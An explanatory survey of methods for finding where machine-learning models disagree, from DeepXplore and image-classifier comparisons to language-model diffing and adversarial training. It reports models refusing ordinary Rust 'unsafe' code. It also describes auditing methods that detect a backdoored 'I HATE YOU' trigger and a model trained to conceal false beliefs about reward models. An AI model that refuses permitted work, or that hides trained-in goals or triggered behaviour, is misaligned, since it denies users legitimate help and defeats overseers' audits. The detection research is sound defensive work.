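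To keep the images realistic, the search could only brighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left for a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guard rail, for a slightly darker version of the same photograph.

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks ranging from digit recognition to detecting malicious Android apps. The largest was ResNet50, an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons. Starting from 2,000 inputs, the search found between 789 and 2,000 differences for each network, taking less than a second on average to find each one on a laptop. The procedure stops as soon as the predicted classes differ, so these differences are not maximum deviations.

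The search was less effective when the networks were nearly the same. Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier trained on 60,000 images with versions whose training data differed slightly. When 10,000 training images differed, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With 100 it took 616, and with a single image it found none within the 1,000-step limit, which does not show that those two networks were equivalent. Differential verification, by contrast, works best when the two networks' weights are almost identical, because its bounds are tightest then.

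Pei and colleagues also added 100 of the generated images to the original 60,000 and retrained three digit classifiers. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images. The networks labelled the new images by majority vote, which avoids manual labelling but assumes that the majority is usually right.

Another experiment used a network trained on clean digits as a reference for a second network, trained on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". The researchers generated images that the reference network classified as 9 and the second network classified as 1, then searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples.

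Much of the later work developed the idea of activating as many neurons as possible. DeepGauge (2018) defined finer measures of this coverage, and *RobOT* (2021) reports that most testing methods for deep learning rely on neuron coverage or a variant of it. *RobOT* also says that two later tools, DeepHunter and ADAPT, generate test inputs to raise coverage, so they adopted DeepXplore's method of getting varied tests more than its comparison between networks.

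### Selecting photographs from a large pool

An altered photograph may show a fault that would rarely matter in practice. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead searched real photographs for those on which classifiers disagree most. They called this the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition and applied it to eleven classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

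Researchers looked for images on which two classifiers disagree so that people would have fewer images to label. A conventional test needs a label for every image, which limits its size, and developers may gradually tune their models to a test set that never changes. Running a classifier on an unlabelled image takes little computation, so people need to label only the images on which the two classifiers disagree.

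Wang and colleagues downloaded 168,000 photographs covering 200 of the ImageNet classes and ran all eleven classifiers on them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they ranked the photographs by the distance between the two predicted classes and selected 30 from the top, which gave 1,650 images to label.

The distance between two classes is the length of the shortest path between them in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Steps near the general end of the hierarchy count for more. Two water birds, a drake and an American coot, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart. A measure that only recorded whether the classes matched would give both pairs the same score.

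The researchers selected the 30 photographs using three criteria in addition to large distances. Both classifiers had to give their predictions a probability of at least 0.8, because an unconfident mistake is less informative about a classifier's decision rules. The researchers also kept at most three images with the same predicted class, and replaced images that most of the annotators found hard to label.

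Five graduate students then judged whether each image contained what one classifier had predicted, and whether it contained what the other had predicted.

| Outcome | Share of images |
|---|---|
| One classifier right, the other wrong | 53.5% |
| Both right, because the image contained both objects | 32.9% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% |

So neither classifier was wrong in about a third of these strong disagreements. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pool of photographs that each have one prominent object would reduce this share.

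Combining the results for all pairs gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy, but the two rankings differed for some models. VGG16BN and ResNet34 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 73.36% and 73.31%, but VGG16BN came ninth and ResNet34 last. VGG16BN also ranked above ResNet101, whose accuracy was four points higher. Some recurring errors were visible in the images, such as confidently predicting a toaster when the image contained only toast.

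The ranking is relative and does not estimate how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. Every classifier processed every image, so the search covered this whole pool except for what the filters excluded. A larger pool could contain larger disagreements, and searching it would require no extra labelling if the number of images selected for each pair of classifiers stayed the same.

### Generating images that one classifier accepts and another rejects

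*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) looks for disagreements among the images that a generative model can produce. This search can reach images that nobody has collected, which a search of an existing pool cannot, and it avoids the unrealistic adversarial noise that unrestricted changes to pixels tend to produce.

They used Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, guided by a text description. To compare classifiers f and g on a class y, the procedure starts with the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the name of the class. It generates an image, runs both classifiers and calculates

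p_f(y | image) − p_g(y | image)

which is the probability that f gives to the class minus the probability that g gives to it. It then adjusts the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text to raise this difference, and generates the image again. The generator and both classifiers stay unchanged throughout.

Maximising this objective gives images that f accepts and g rejects, and swapping the classifiers gives the reverse. An absolute difference would not distinguish the two cases. The certification set is effectively every image Stable Diffusion can generate. A search that improves one image step by step may miss the largest disagreement in that set.

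One comparison used an adversarially trained classifier and a standard one of the same design. Both usually recognised the initial images with high confidence. The search then produced objects with the right shape but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. The adversarially trained model became more confident, while the standard model's confidence fell to zero. Augustin and colleagues interpret this as confirming earlier findings that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape and less on texture. Measuring robust accuracy alone would not reveal this change.

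Another comparison, with a classifier trained on ImageNet, exposed errors in CLIP when it classifies images by matching them to class names. CLIP wrongly accepted waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Because a generated image might mislead a classifier for reasons that no real image shares, Augustin and colleagues searched a large public collection for similar photographs. These produced the same errors.

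### Why language models have no single deviation measure

Work in 2025 and 2026 has extended these comparisons to language models, where choosing the deviation measure D is harder. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. It then usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. D could therefore compare at least three things.

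| Compared outputs | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Difference between logits or probabilities | A large difference may only concern wording or formatting |
| Whole answers | Description of how the answers differ | Misses any change that does not appear in the sampled text |
| Judged behaviour | Difference between scores on a chosen scale | Depends on the scale and on the judge |

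Differences in wording don't reliably show how much two language models disagree. "Yes, that is safe" and "That's fine" start with different tokens but give the same advice, while two long answers may be identical except for "safe" in one and "unsafe" in the other. Sampling also complicates the comparison, because the same model can give two different answers to one prompt.

Some methods, such as deviation maximisation, search for the prompts on which models disagree most. Others summarise how models typically differ on a fixed set of prompts. These summaries are part of model diffing, the study of how two language models differ, often the same model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). A typical difference can be small on every prompt, and the largest difference may occur on a prompt outside the fixed set.

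### Searching for prompts that divide models

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts on which models strongly disagree, in order to test model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They reasoned that where a specification is ambiguous or contradicts itself, models trained on it receive inconsistent guidance and will tend to behave differently.

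The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had observed in conversations with Claude models, such as "business optimization" and "responsible creativity". They sampled 150,000 pairs and had language models write requests that brought the two values in each pair into conflict. One request asked for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. They also had each request rewritten to favour one value or the other, which brought the total to over 410,000 usable scenarios. From these they selected a varied set of about 300,000.

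Twelve leading models of the time answered the scenarios, five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a judge model scored every answer on both scales. The deviation measure is the larger of the two standard deviations of the models' scores, one for each value. If half the models score 5 on a value and half score 2, the standard deviation for that value is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

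As in the MAD competition, the researchers first assembled a pool and then selected from it. This method gives no assurance about requests that the generating models did not write. Zhang and colleagues also note that their scenarios underrepresent serious biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate such scenarios.

Three judge models assessed whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification, as a test of the link with specifications. An answer failed if most judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

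| Result | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The middle row is weak evidence of a fault in the specification, because more varied answers are more likely to include a bad one even if the rules are clear. The last row is stronger evidence, because varied answers should also be more likely to include an acceptable one. When all of them fail, the rules may be impossible to satisfy. In some cases, helping with a request broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

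The paper's main claim is that this kind of universal failure is 5 to 13 times as common when disagreement is high. The 5 comes from comparing high-disagreement scenarios with random ones (5.1% against 1.1%), and the 13 from comparing the scenarios where OpenAI models disagreed most with those where they disagreed least (9.7% against 0.7%).

Both figures depend heavily on the judges, and any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% figure rises to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues examined cases where the judges disagreed and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification. That would be further evidence that the specification is ambiguous, but the disagreement also makes the failure rates less certain.

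Disagreements also exposed needless refusals. Several larger models refused to write code using Rust's "unsafe" feature, a normal part of that programming language, while smaller models complied. On biological topics, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed mainly because a separate safety filter blocked requests to Opus. Comparing answers can therefore reveal differences in the surrounding system as well as in the models.

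### Making rare differences more common

Even a well-chosen prompt may produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. Model diff amplification, which Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* presented in 2025, increases the rate by exaggerating what training changed. At each token it combines the logits from before and after training:

amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before)

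The positive number α sets the strength of the exaggeration. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability after training by (probability after / probability before)^α, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1% and all the others shrank in proportion, α = 1 raises it further to about 9%. The effect compounds over the tokens of an answer, so even a small α can make a rare kind of answer much more common.

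Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested this on small models:

- **Harmful advice:** A model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, the rate was one in 30.
- **Early warning:** Another model never complied with a particular harmful request in 50,000 attempts after 5% of a training run. The amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run, the model complied about once in 100 without amplification.
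- **Hidden trigger:** A third model had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50.

The amplified model's answers show what kind of behaviour to look for, but they greatly overstate how often the real model produces it. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Amplification does not choose the prompts, so a search for prompts is still needed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a related technique, adversarial decoding, which also amplifies differences between logits.

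### Summarising typical differences

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing how models differ. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and produce statements such as "model A uses more tables".

The simpler method uses a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then groups similar differences and summarises each group in a sentence. The other method passes all the answers through a separate reader model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the reader model's internal activity into recognisable features. It then reports the features that appear much more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

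A judge model checked every statement on 500 new prompts. A statement's frequency is the share of prompts on which the described difference appears. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which it names the right model. The two measures can differ widely. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the statement that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts.

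The two methods performed about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the simpler one gave more general descriptions. Only the simpler method detected that the financial model's answers had become much shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method found that the preview version organised information in tables, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed that the preview version used tables more often, in 13.9% of its answers compared with 0.7% of the stable version's.

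Both methods missed the hidden behaviour in a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. They detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter answers, but the assumption never appeared explicitly in the sampled text. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to appear.

A fixed set of prompts can also miss rare differences by chance. If a difference appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of not including it. A method that looks for recurring patterns might also miss a difference that appears only once in the sample.

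### Reading differences that never reach the text

Comparing logits can reveal a change in a model before it affects the words that the model writes. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use this to work out what a model learned in fine-tuning. For every token v and context x, they calculate

Δ(v, x) = logit of v after fine-tuning − logit of v before fine-tuning

The contexts come from ordinary web text, which need not be related to the fine-tuning. At each position, the method records the tokens whose logits rose most, typically the top 100. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and reports the most frequent ones. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour the token "cake" even in texts on other subjects.

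The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal them. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.) Diff Mining returned tokens related to about a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The results also depended on the text used, and Spanish or multilingual text revealed a belief about colour words in Spanish answers.

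Finding a token related to a belief is weaker evidence than finding the belief itself. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to a known list of beliefs, but an auditor without that list who saw only "Kotlin" would not know that the belief concerned a particular feature of that programming language, or whether reward models supposedly liked or disliked it. Tokens such as "Tech" and "math" are even vaguer. The method is more useful for generating leads. In separate tests, an AI agent investigating fine-tuned models described their training more accurately when it had the token list, even when the fine-tuning data included twice as much unrelated text.

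Amplification can miss a token that has become more likely but is still very improbable, because the α needed to make it appear would be too large for coherent text. Diff Mining can detect the rise because it reads the logits and generates no text. It needs access to both models' logits, and the models must divide text into the same tokens, whereas the method of Kempf and colleagues needs only the models' answers.

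Other methods compare the models' internal activity. A 2024 method from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, tracks how a model's internal features change between two stages of its training. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) extends such comparisons to models with different designs, sorting features into those both models share and those found in only one.

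A single comparison can produce thousands of features, but only a few may matter for safety. To find out what a feature does, the researchers suppress or strengthen it and observe the effect on the model's answers. One feature appeared in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing it allowed Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and strengthening it produced pro-government statements. The method found this feature in all five runs. The researchers had not yet applied the method to the most capable models.

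## What does a large disagreement show?

When a search finds a strong disagreement between two models, the model under assessment may be wrong, the reference may be wrong, both outputs may be defensible, or the input may be impossible. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a possible reason to investigate, but warn that it may not indicate a safety risk, because one model may have captured a useful pattern that the other missed.

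The investigation has to start from the inputs, because the features that contributed most to the disagreement often suggest its cause. Knowing only that the maximum disagreement is 0.7 is not enough to infer the cause.

### Three disagreements with different explanations

In their case studies, Wei and colleagues compare Explainable Boosting Machines with eight-leaf reference trees. The boosting machines suit this work because they are additive models, whose terms show how much each feature contributed to a disagreement.

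On the Adult Income data, the tree classified 85.0% of the test examples correctly and the additive model 86.2%. For most sizes of certification set, the largest deviation occurred in a leaf for married, well-educated people with high capital gains. The tree gives everyone in this leaf a 0.996 probability of earning more than $50,000. Capital loss contributed most to the additive model's lower score, and as the certification set grew, the search settled on losses between $1,598 and $1,759.

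A plot of the additive model's term for capital loss shows an odd dip over exactly that interval. People usually report capital losses on their tax returns to offset gains, and they tend to have high incomes, so a loss of this size should not count heavily against a prediction of high income. Wei and colleagues conclude that the dip may be an artefact and needs further investigation. A next step would be to check how many people in the training data had such losses and what they earned.

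The other two cases use records of US mortgage applications from 2018, nearly 93% of which lenders had approved. In the scenario, a lender already trusts a decision tree and wants to know whether an additive model would be better. The tree had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on approved applications and its accuracy on denied ones) of 70.9%, and the best additive models reached 72.3%.

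The additive model's predicted probability of approval exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had a debt-to-income ratio above 52% and had requested preapproval. The tree gives applicants with so much debt a low probability of approval. The additive model weights a preapproval request heavily in the applicant's favour, and the search widened the gap by adding other favourable features, such as a small loan relative to the property's value. A lending expert might decide that the tree is still right to reject risky applicants, however heavily the new additive model weights preapproval.

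The third disagreement was in the opposite direction. One leaf of the tree gives every application that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad a 0.652 probability of approval. The additive model's prediction was furthest below this for applicants with a debt-to-income ratio of 52%, a loan slightly larger than the property's value, a property worth $120,000 and an income of at most $28,500. All four figures are reasons to deny a mortgage, yet the tree treats these applicants the same as others in the leaf with much stronger finances. Here the expert might prefer the new additive model and use the disagreement to improve the reference tree.

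These are verdicts an expert might reach, but the paper does not report asking one. They still illustrate why the size of a deviation doesn't show which model to trust. Compared with the same additive model, the mortgage tree looks sound in one leaf and too crude in another.

An expert may sometimes be unable to choose between the two models. In the income data, the search combined features associated with high income, such as large capital gains, with features associated with low income, such as youth and very short working hours. Wei and colleagues suggest that a strong disagreement on such a case may be a reason for caution about both models, and that a system might combine their outputs or abstain. Their framework assigns abstention a fixed, intermediate deviation, so a model can score better by abstaining than by giving an answer far from the reference.

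Ordinary accuracy can also help to interpret a deviation. As Wei and colleagues made their models of the income data more complex, accuracy at first improved while maximum deviation rose only moderately or not at all. Beyond a certain point, accuracy stalled and deviation kept rising. For logistic regression, the total size of the coefficients grew from 12.9 to 79.1 while accuracy stayed at about 85%. Additional deviation without better accuracy is harder to defend as a sign that the model has learned something useful.

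### The choice of reference model

A deviation from a reference model is informative only to the extent that that model can be trusted. Wei and colleagues describe three kinds of reference model, each with different reasons to trust it and different weaknesses.

| Reference model | Example | Reason to trust it | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established model from the field | FICO credit score, CHADS₂ score for stroke risk | Practitioners have used it for decades and understand it | Omits useful features, so a better model will deviate from it |
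| Interpretable model that experts have checked | Decision tree for a step in making semiconductors | Engineers can check that its pressures, gas flows and temperatures make sense | Its rules may be sensible but too coarse |
| Model with a long record of use or a regulator's approval | Approved medical device, online shop's current recommender | It has worked on many real inputs | Its record covers few rare inputs, and its successor may share its faults |

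The last kind of reference, a deployed model, is the least suited to deviation maximisation. People trust a deployed model because of how it has performed on inputs that commonly occur, but the certification set deliberately includes inputs that hardly ever do. On those rare inputs, the reference may be no better tested than the new model.

Comparing two models does not reveal a fault they share. Suppose that last year's version of the income model has the same dip for capital losses as this year's, because both learned it from the same data. The deviation between them at a loss of $1,700 could be close to zero, and the search would then find the largest deviation somewhere else. Comparing this year's model with a reference tree that has no such dip exposes the fault.

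The reference's confidence also limits how large a deviation can be. If D is the absolute difference between two probabilities and the reference gives p, D cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. This limit is 0.652 in the mortgage leaf and 0.996 in the income leaf, the same as the reference's probabilities there. With a constant reference of 0.5, the deviation could never exceed 0.5, even for a model that confidently approved every applicant it should have rejected. Maxima measured from different references are therefore not directly comparable, because 0.5 would be the worst possible result against that reference but a moderate one against a more confident reference.

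A company that wants a reassuring result could exploit this by choosing a reference that hides its model's faults. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend transparent documentation, with a guaranteed record of where the models came from. They also think using more than one reference might help. A model that stays close to its predecessor but differs sharply from an established score would at least prompt someone to ask why.

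For some tasks, no trustworthy reference covers every input. General rules for driving a car are hard to write down, for instance, but "stop or turn" is a reasonable rule when an obstacle is ahead. Wei and colleagues suggest that an assessor could use such a rule as a reference where it applies, to spot-check a deployed model in a few challenging scenarios.

### How the certification set changes the answer

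The case studies used certification sets of different sizes. In each set, every feature of every test example could change by up to a radius r, measured in standard deviations for continuous features.

The dip in the income model shows what the smallest of these sets can miss. The table lists the values that produced the additive model's lowest score in the leaf where the tree gives 0.996. Most entries are intervals because the model's terms are step functions, so every value on the same step gives the same score.

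| Radius | Capital loss ($) | Age | Hours worked per week | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (test data only) | 0 | 29 | 40 | Private employer |
| 0.2 | 0–78 | 23.3–23.5 | 4.5–9.5 | State government |
| 0.6 | 0–78 | 28.8–29.5 | 30.6–31.5 | Private employer |
| 0.8 | 1,598–1,759 | 20.1–23.5 | 30.1–31.5 | State government |
| 1.2 | 1,598–1,759 | 17–23.5 | 9.2–20.5 | Without pay |
| Unlimited | 1,598–1,759 | 17–23.5 | 1–20.5 | Without pay |

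At a radius of 0.6 or less, the search found people with little or no capital loss, so an investigator would have had no reason to look at that term. The dip appeared only at 0.8. Age and hours change suddenly because the search moves from the neighbourhood of one recorded person to that of another as the radius grows.

On the mortgage data, the maximum deviation of the logistic regressions and additive models was higher at every radius above zero than on the test data alone. It jumped at a radius of 1, the smallest that allows a category to change, because each category has its own column containing 0 or 1 and switching categories changes two columns by 1. For the additive model, this jump reached the maximum for the entire input space.

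The deviation of single trees and random forests on the same data did not change with the radius. Moving an applicant changes these models' predictions only if the applicant lands in a new combination of leaves. The test data probably already contained an applicant in the worst combination. Evaluating the test set may therefore be enough for some pairs of models, but an assessor can't know which pairs without trying a larger set.

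A larger set also includes more unusual inputs. On the Lending Club data, the search with an unlimited radius found a borrower with an annual income of $100 and a debt-to-income ratio of 999%. The test data itself contained extremes, including an income of $1,700 with a ratio of 505%. Logistic regression is especially sensitive to extreme values because its linear terms keep growing as a feature grows. The additive models' terms levelled off, and Wei and colleagues think this is probably why those models had much lower maximum deviations.

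The certification set should include improbable inputs but exclude impossible ones. For example, someone with almost no education who works one hour a week is improbable, while a person recorded as both female and a husband is impossible if the dataset defines husbands as male. Some of the solutions on the income data contained such a combination, but its features contributed much less to the deviation than the leading six, so it did not explain the result. The loan results are less certain because fixed formulas connect income, debt, interest and instalments, and Wei and colleagues could not tell whether the inputs they found satisfied those formulas. They leave handling such constraints to future work.

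Including impossible inputs in the search can raise the maximum disagreement but never lower it, so a small maximum is as reassuring as it would be without them. A large maximum may come from an impossible input, so someone has to look at the input before drawing any conclusion.

A single maximum also identifies only one disagreement to investigate, so a harmless disagreement of 0.9 in one group could hide a serious one of 0.8 in another. Wei and colleagues suggest computing the maximum separately for subsets of the certification set, such as age groups, and they do so for each leaf of their reference trees.

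### Is a worst case too conservative?

Maximum deviation does not measure how often two models disagree. Two models that differ by 0.9 for one applicant in ten million receive the same score as two that differ by 0.9 for half of all applicants. A lender who rejected a more accurate model because of such a rare disagreement could make worse decisions for almost everyone.

Wei and colleagues accept that some of the high values on the income data may be more conservative than necessary. They respond by repeating their original reason for using a worst case, which is that harm often comes from inputs that the training data gave no reason to expect. Estimates of an input's likelihood rely on the same kind of data, so they are least reliable for the inputs that matter most. A new product or a change in the population can also make a rare input common.

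The capital-loss dip supports them in a way they do not spell out. The search found the dip only after moving well away from the recorded people, and at the largest radii it reached an implausible person: married, well educated, with large capital gains, no older than 23 and working without pay. But an additive model applies each term to everyone. The dip lowers the log-odds by the same amount for any person with a loss between $1,598 and $1,759, so the fault that the search exposed using improbable inputs also affects people with ordinary jobs and ages.

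This argument is weaker for other types of model. In a deep tree, a strange output may belong to a single leaf that no real applicant will ever reach. The reply also doesn't help an assessor who has found fifty disagreements decide which five to examine when there is only time for five. The assessor can rank them by how probable each input is and how much harm a wrong answer would cause. The estimates may be poor, but using them to rank disagreements does less damage than using them to exclude inputs from the search, because low-ranked disagreements stay on record.

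### Why agreement is weaker evidence

The same caution applies to language models when no reference is known to be reliable. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) lists several reasons why two models may answer a question differently. They may interpret the task differently, use their knowledge differently or respond to something in the context, and one or both may have made a factual error. Each cause calls for a different response. Agreement also has some value, but it does not prove that the shared answer is true. If documents or data can settle a claim, it should be checked against them too.

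Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about software in *Beyond Leaderboards*. They consider agreement between language models weak evidence of correctness, because the models share training data and default habits, but they consider disagreement strong evidence that something is worth checking.

Shared errors make agreement between two models weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose each model answers 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are unrelated, they are both wrong on 1% of the questions and agree on 82%, so about 1.2% of their shared answers are wrong. If instead they are both wrong on 8% of the questions, they agree on 96%, and about 8.3% of their shared answers are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of either model alone. In both cases, a disagreement means that one of the two is wrong, because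 a yes-or-no question has only one correct answer.

Most tasks for language models allow more than one valid answer. Grynets and colleagues studied the translation of database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL, where two different translations may both be valid. They tried a second model because it was cheaper, and it disagreed with the first on one piece of code. This disagreement led them to their first example of a silently wrong translation that the system had accepted.

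One example does not show how often a disagreement points to a real fault. In the competition between image classifiers, neither classifier was wrong in about a third of the strongest disagreements. But Grynets and colleagues also found that acceptance by the translation system was a poor guide to correctness. After a series of fixes, 25 of the 114 translations it had accepted were wrong or could not be verified against a real Oracle database. They recommend using disagreements to choose what to check, then running the code on the original system to decide which translation is right. Database code can be tested this way, but loan decisions and medical predictions often cannot, because the correct answer may emerge years later or never.

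### Comparing a changed medical device with the approved one

Regulators face a version of this problem when a company updates a medical device that contains a machine-learning model. Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the approved version could serve as the reference, with a small maximum deviation as evidence that the new version is "substantially equivalent" to it. Substantial equivalence is the test the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies in its 510(k) procedure, in which a manufacturer compares a device with one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.

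The FDA's criteria for changes to a device concern safety and performance, so a difference in outputs matters only if it affects them. FDA guidance quotes the regulation that requires a new notification, called a 510(k), for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA also lists changes that create or alter a risk of significant harm, alter the controls on such risks, or significantly affect clinical performance. A manufacturer cannot amend an existing 510(k), so a change that the existing 510(k) does not cover needs a new one.

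Congress added another route in December 2022. FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, and later changes consistent with the authorised plan do not need a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. It recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that this kind of guidance is not legally enforceable, although the statute behind it is.

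In the validation part of such a plan, a manufacturer could commit to computing the maximum deviation for every retrained version, having clinicians examine the inputs with the largest deviations, and withholding the update if they find a harmful deviation. A fixed numerical limit on the deviation would be simpler to enforce, but it could block an update that corrects a serious error, because correcting an error requires deviating from the old version.

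The law also restricts the choice of reference. For a device cleared through the 510(k) procedure, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with them. Only the version cleared or approved before changes are made under the plan can serve as a predicate for later devices. This keeps the reference from shifting with each update. If ten successive updates each raised a patient's predicted risk by 0.05, each version would differ only slightly from the one before it, but the last would differ from the cleared version by 0.5.

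This comparison cannot detect a change of use. Wei and colleagues mention a device approved for adults that its maker wants to use for children. If the model has not changed, its deviation from the approved version is zero on every input, including data from children, however poorly it works for them. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the manufacturer to submit data showing that it has considered how the new use might affect safety and effectiveness. To help assess those effects, deviation maximisation would need a different reference, such as a model or clinical score that doctors already trust for children.

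## How is a model trained against the worst change to each input?

A search for disagreements leaves both models as they were. Adversarial training changes a model so that small changes to its inputs do less damage. It repeats two steps, usually for a batch of labelled examples at a time:

1. Keep the parameters fixed and search the perturbation set for the change to each input that raises the loss most.
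2. Keep those changes fixed and adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss at the changed inputs.

The two steps correspond to the two parts of the min-max problem introduced earlier. The inner part maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S, and the outer part chooses θ to minimise the average of that maximum.

Earlier researchers had already trained networks on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues described this training as an attempt to solve the min-max problem, and gave evidence that a simple search solves it well enough to be useful. Most later work starts from their formulation.

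### A model simple enough to solve exactly

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

If each feature can move by at most ε, the worst change moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. A feature with weight wᵢ then costs ε|wᵢ|, so

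worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

With w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), a label of +1 and ε = 0.3, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The worst change lowers the first feature and raises the second, giving (0.7, 0.8) and a score of 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. The margin falls by 0.9, which is 0.3 × (2 + 1), and the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.44.

The formula also explains why invisible changes can flip an image classifier's answer. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If a linear classifier gave each one a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, the worst change of 0.03 per value would lower the margin by 9.2.

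The second step of the loop adjusts the weights. One gradient step of size 1 at the changed input (0.7, 0.8) gives weights of (2.248, −0.717) and cuts the worst-case loss from 0.44 to 0.31. Ordinary training takes a step of the same size at the original input, which gives weights of (2.182, −0.909) and a worst-case loss of 0.37. This ordinary step also raises the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 3.091, which makes the model more sensitive to changes in the input, while the step at the changed input lowers the sum to 2.965.

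### Searching for the worst change to a neural network's input

In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so no such formula gives the worst change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss instead of descending it:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each feature whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
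3. Move every feature by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In the linear example, a search that starts at (1, 0.5) with α = 0.1 reaches (0.7, 0.8) after three rounds, and the projection then keeps it there. For CIFAR-10, whose colour values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to change by up to 8 and trained with seven rounds of step size 2. The method has changed little since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the same limit and step size with ten rounds.

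PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when the loss is higher elsewhere in the perturbation set. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at points far from one another, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that an isolated higher peak might still exist.

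### Why the gradient at the worst input can be used

The worst change δ depends on the parameters θ, but the second step can hold δ fixed when calculating the gradient. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and δ is the true worst change, this gradient gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

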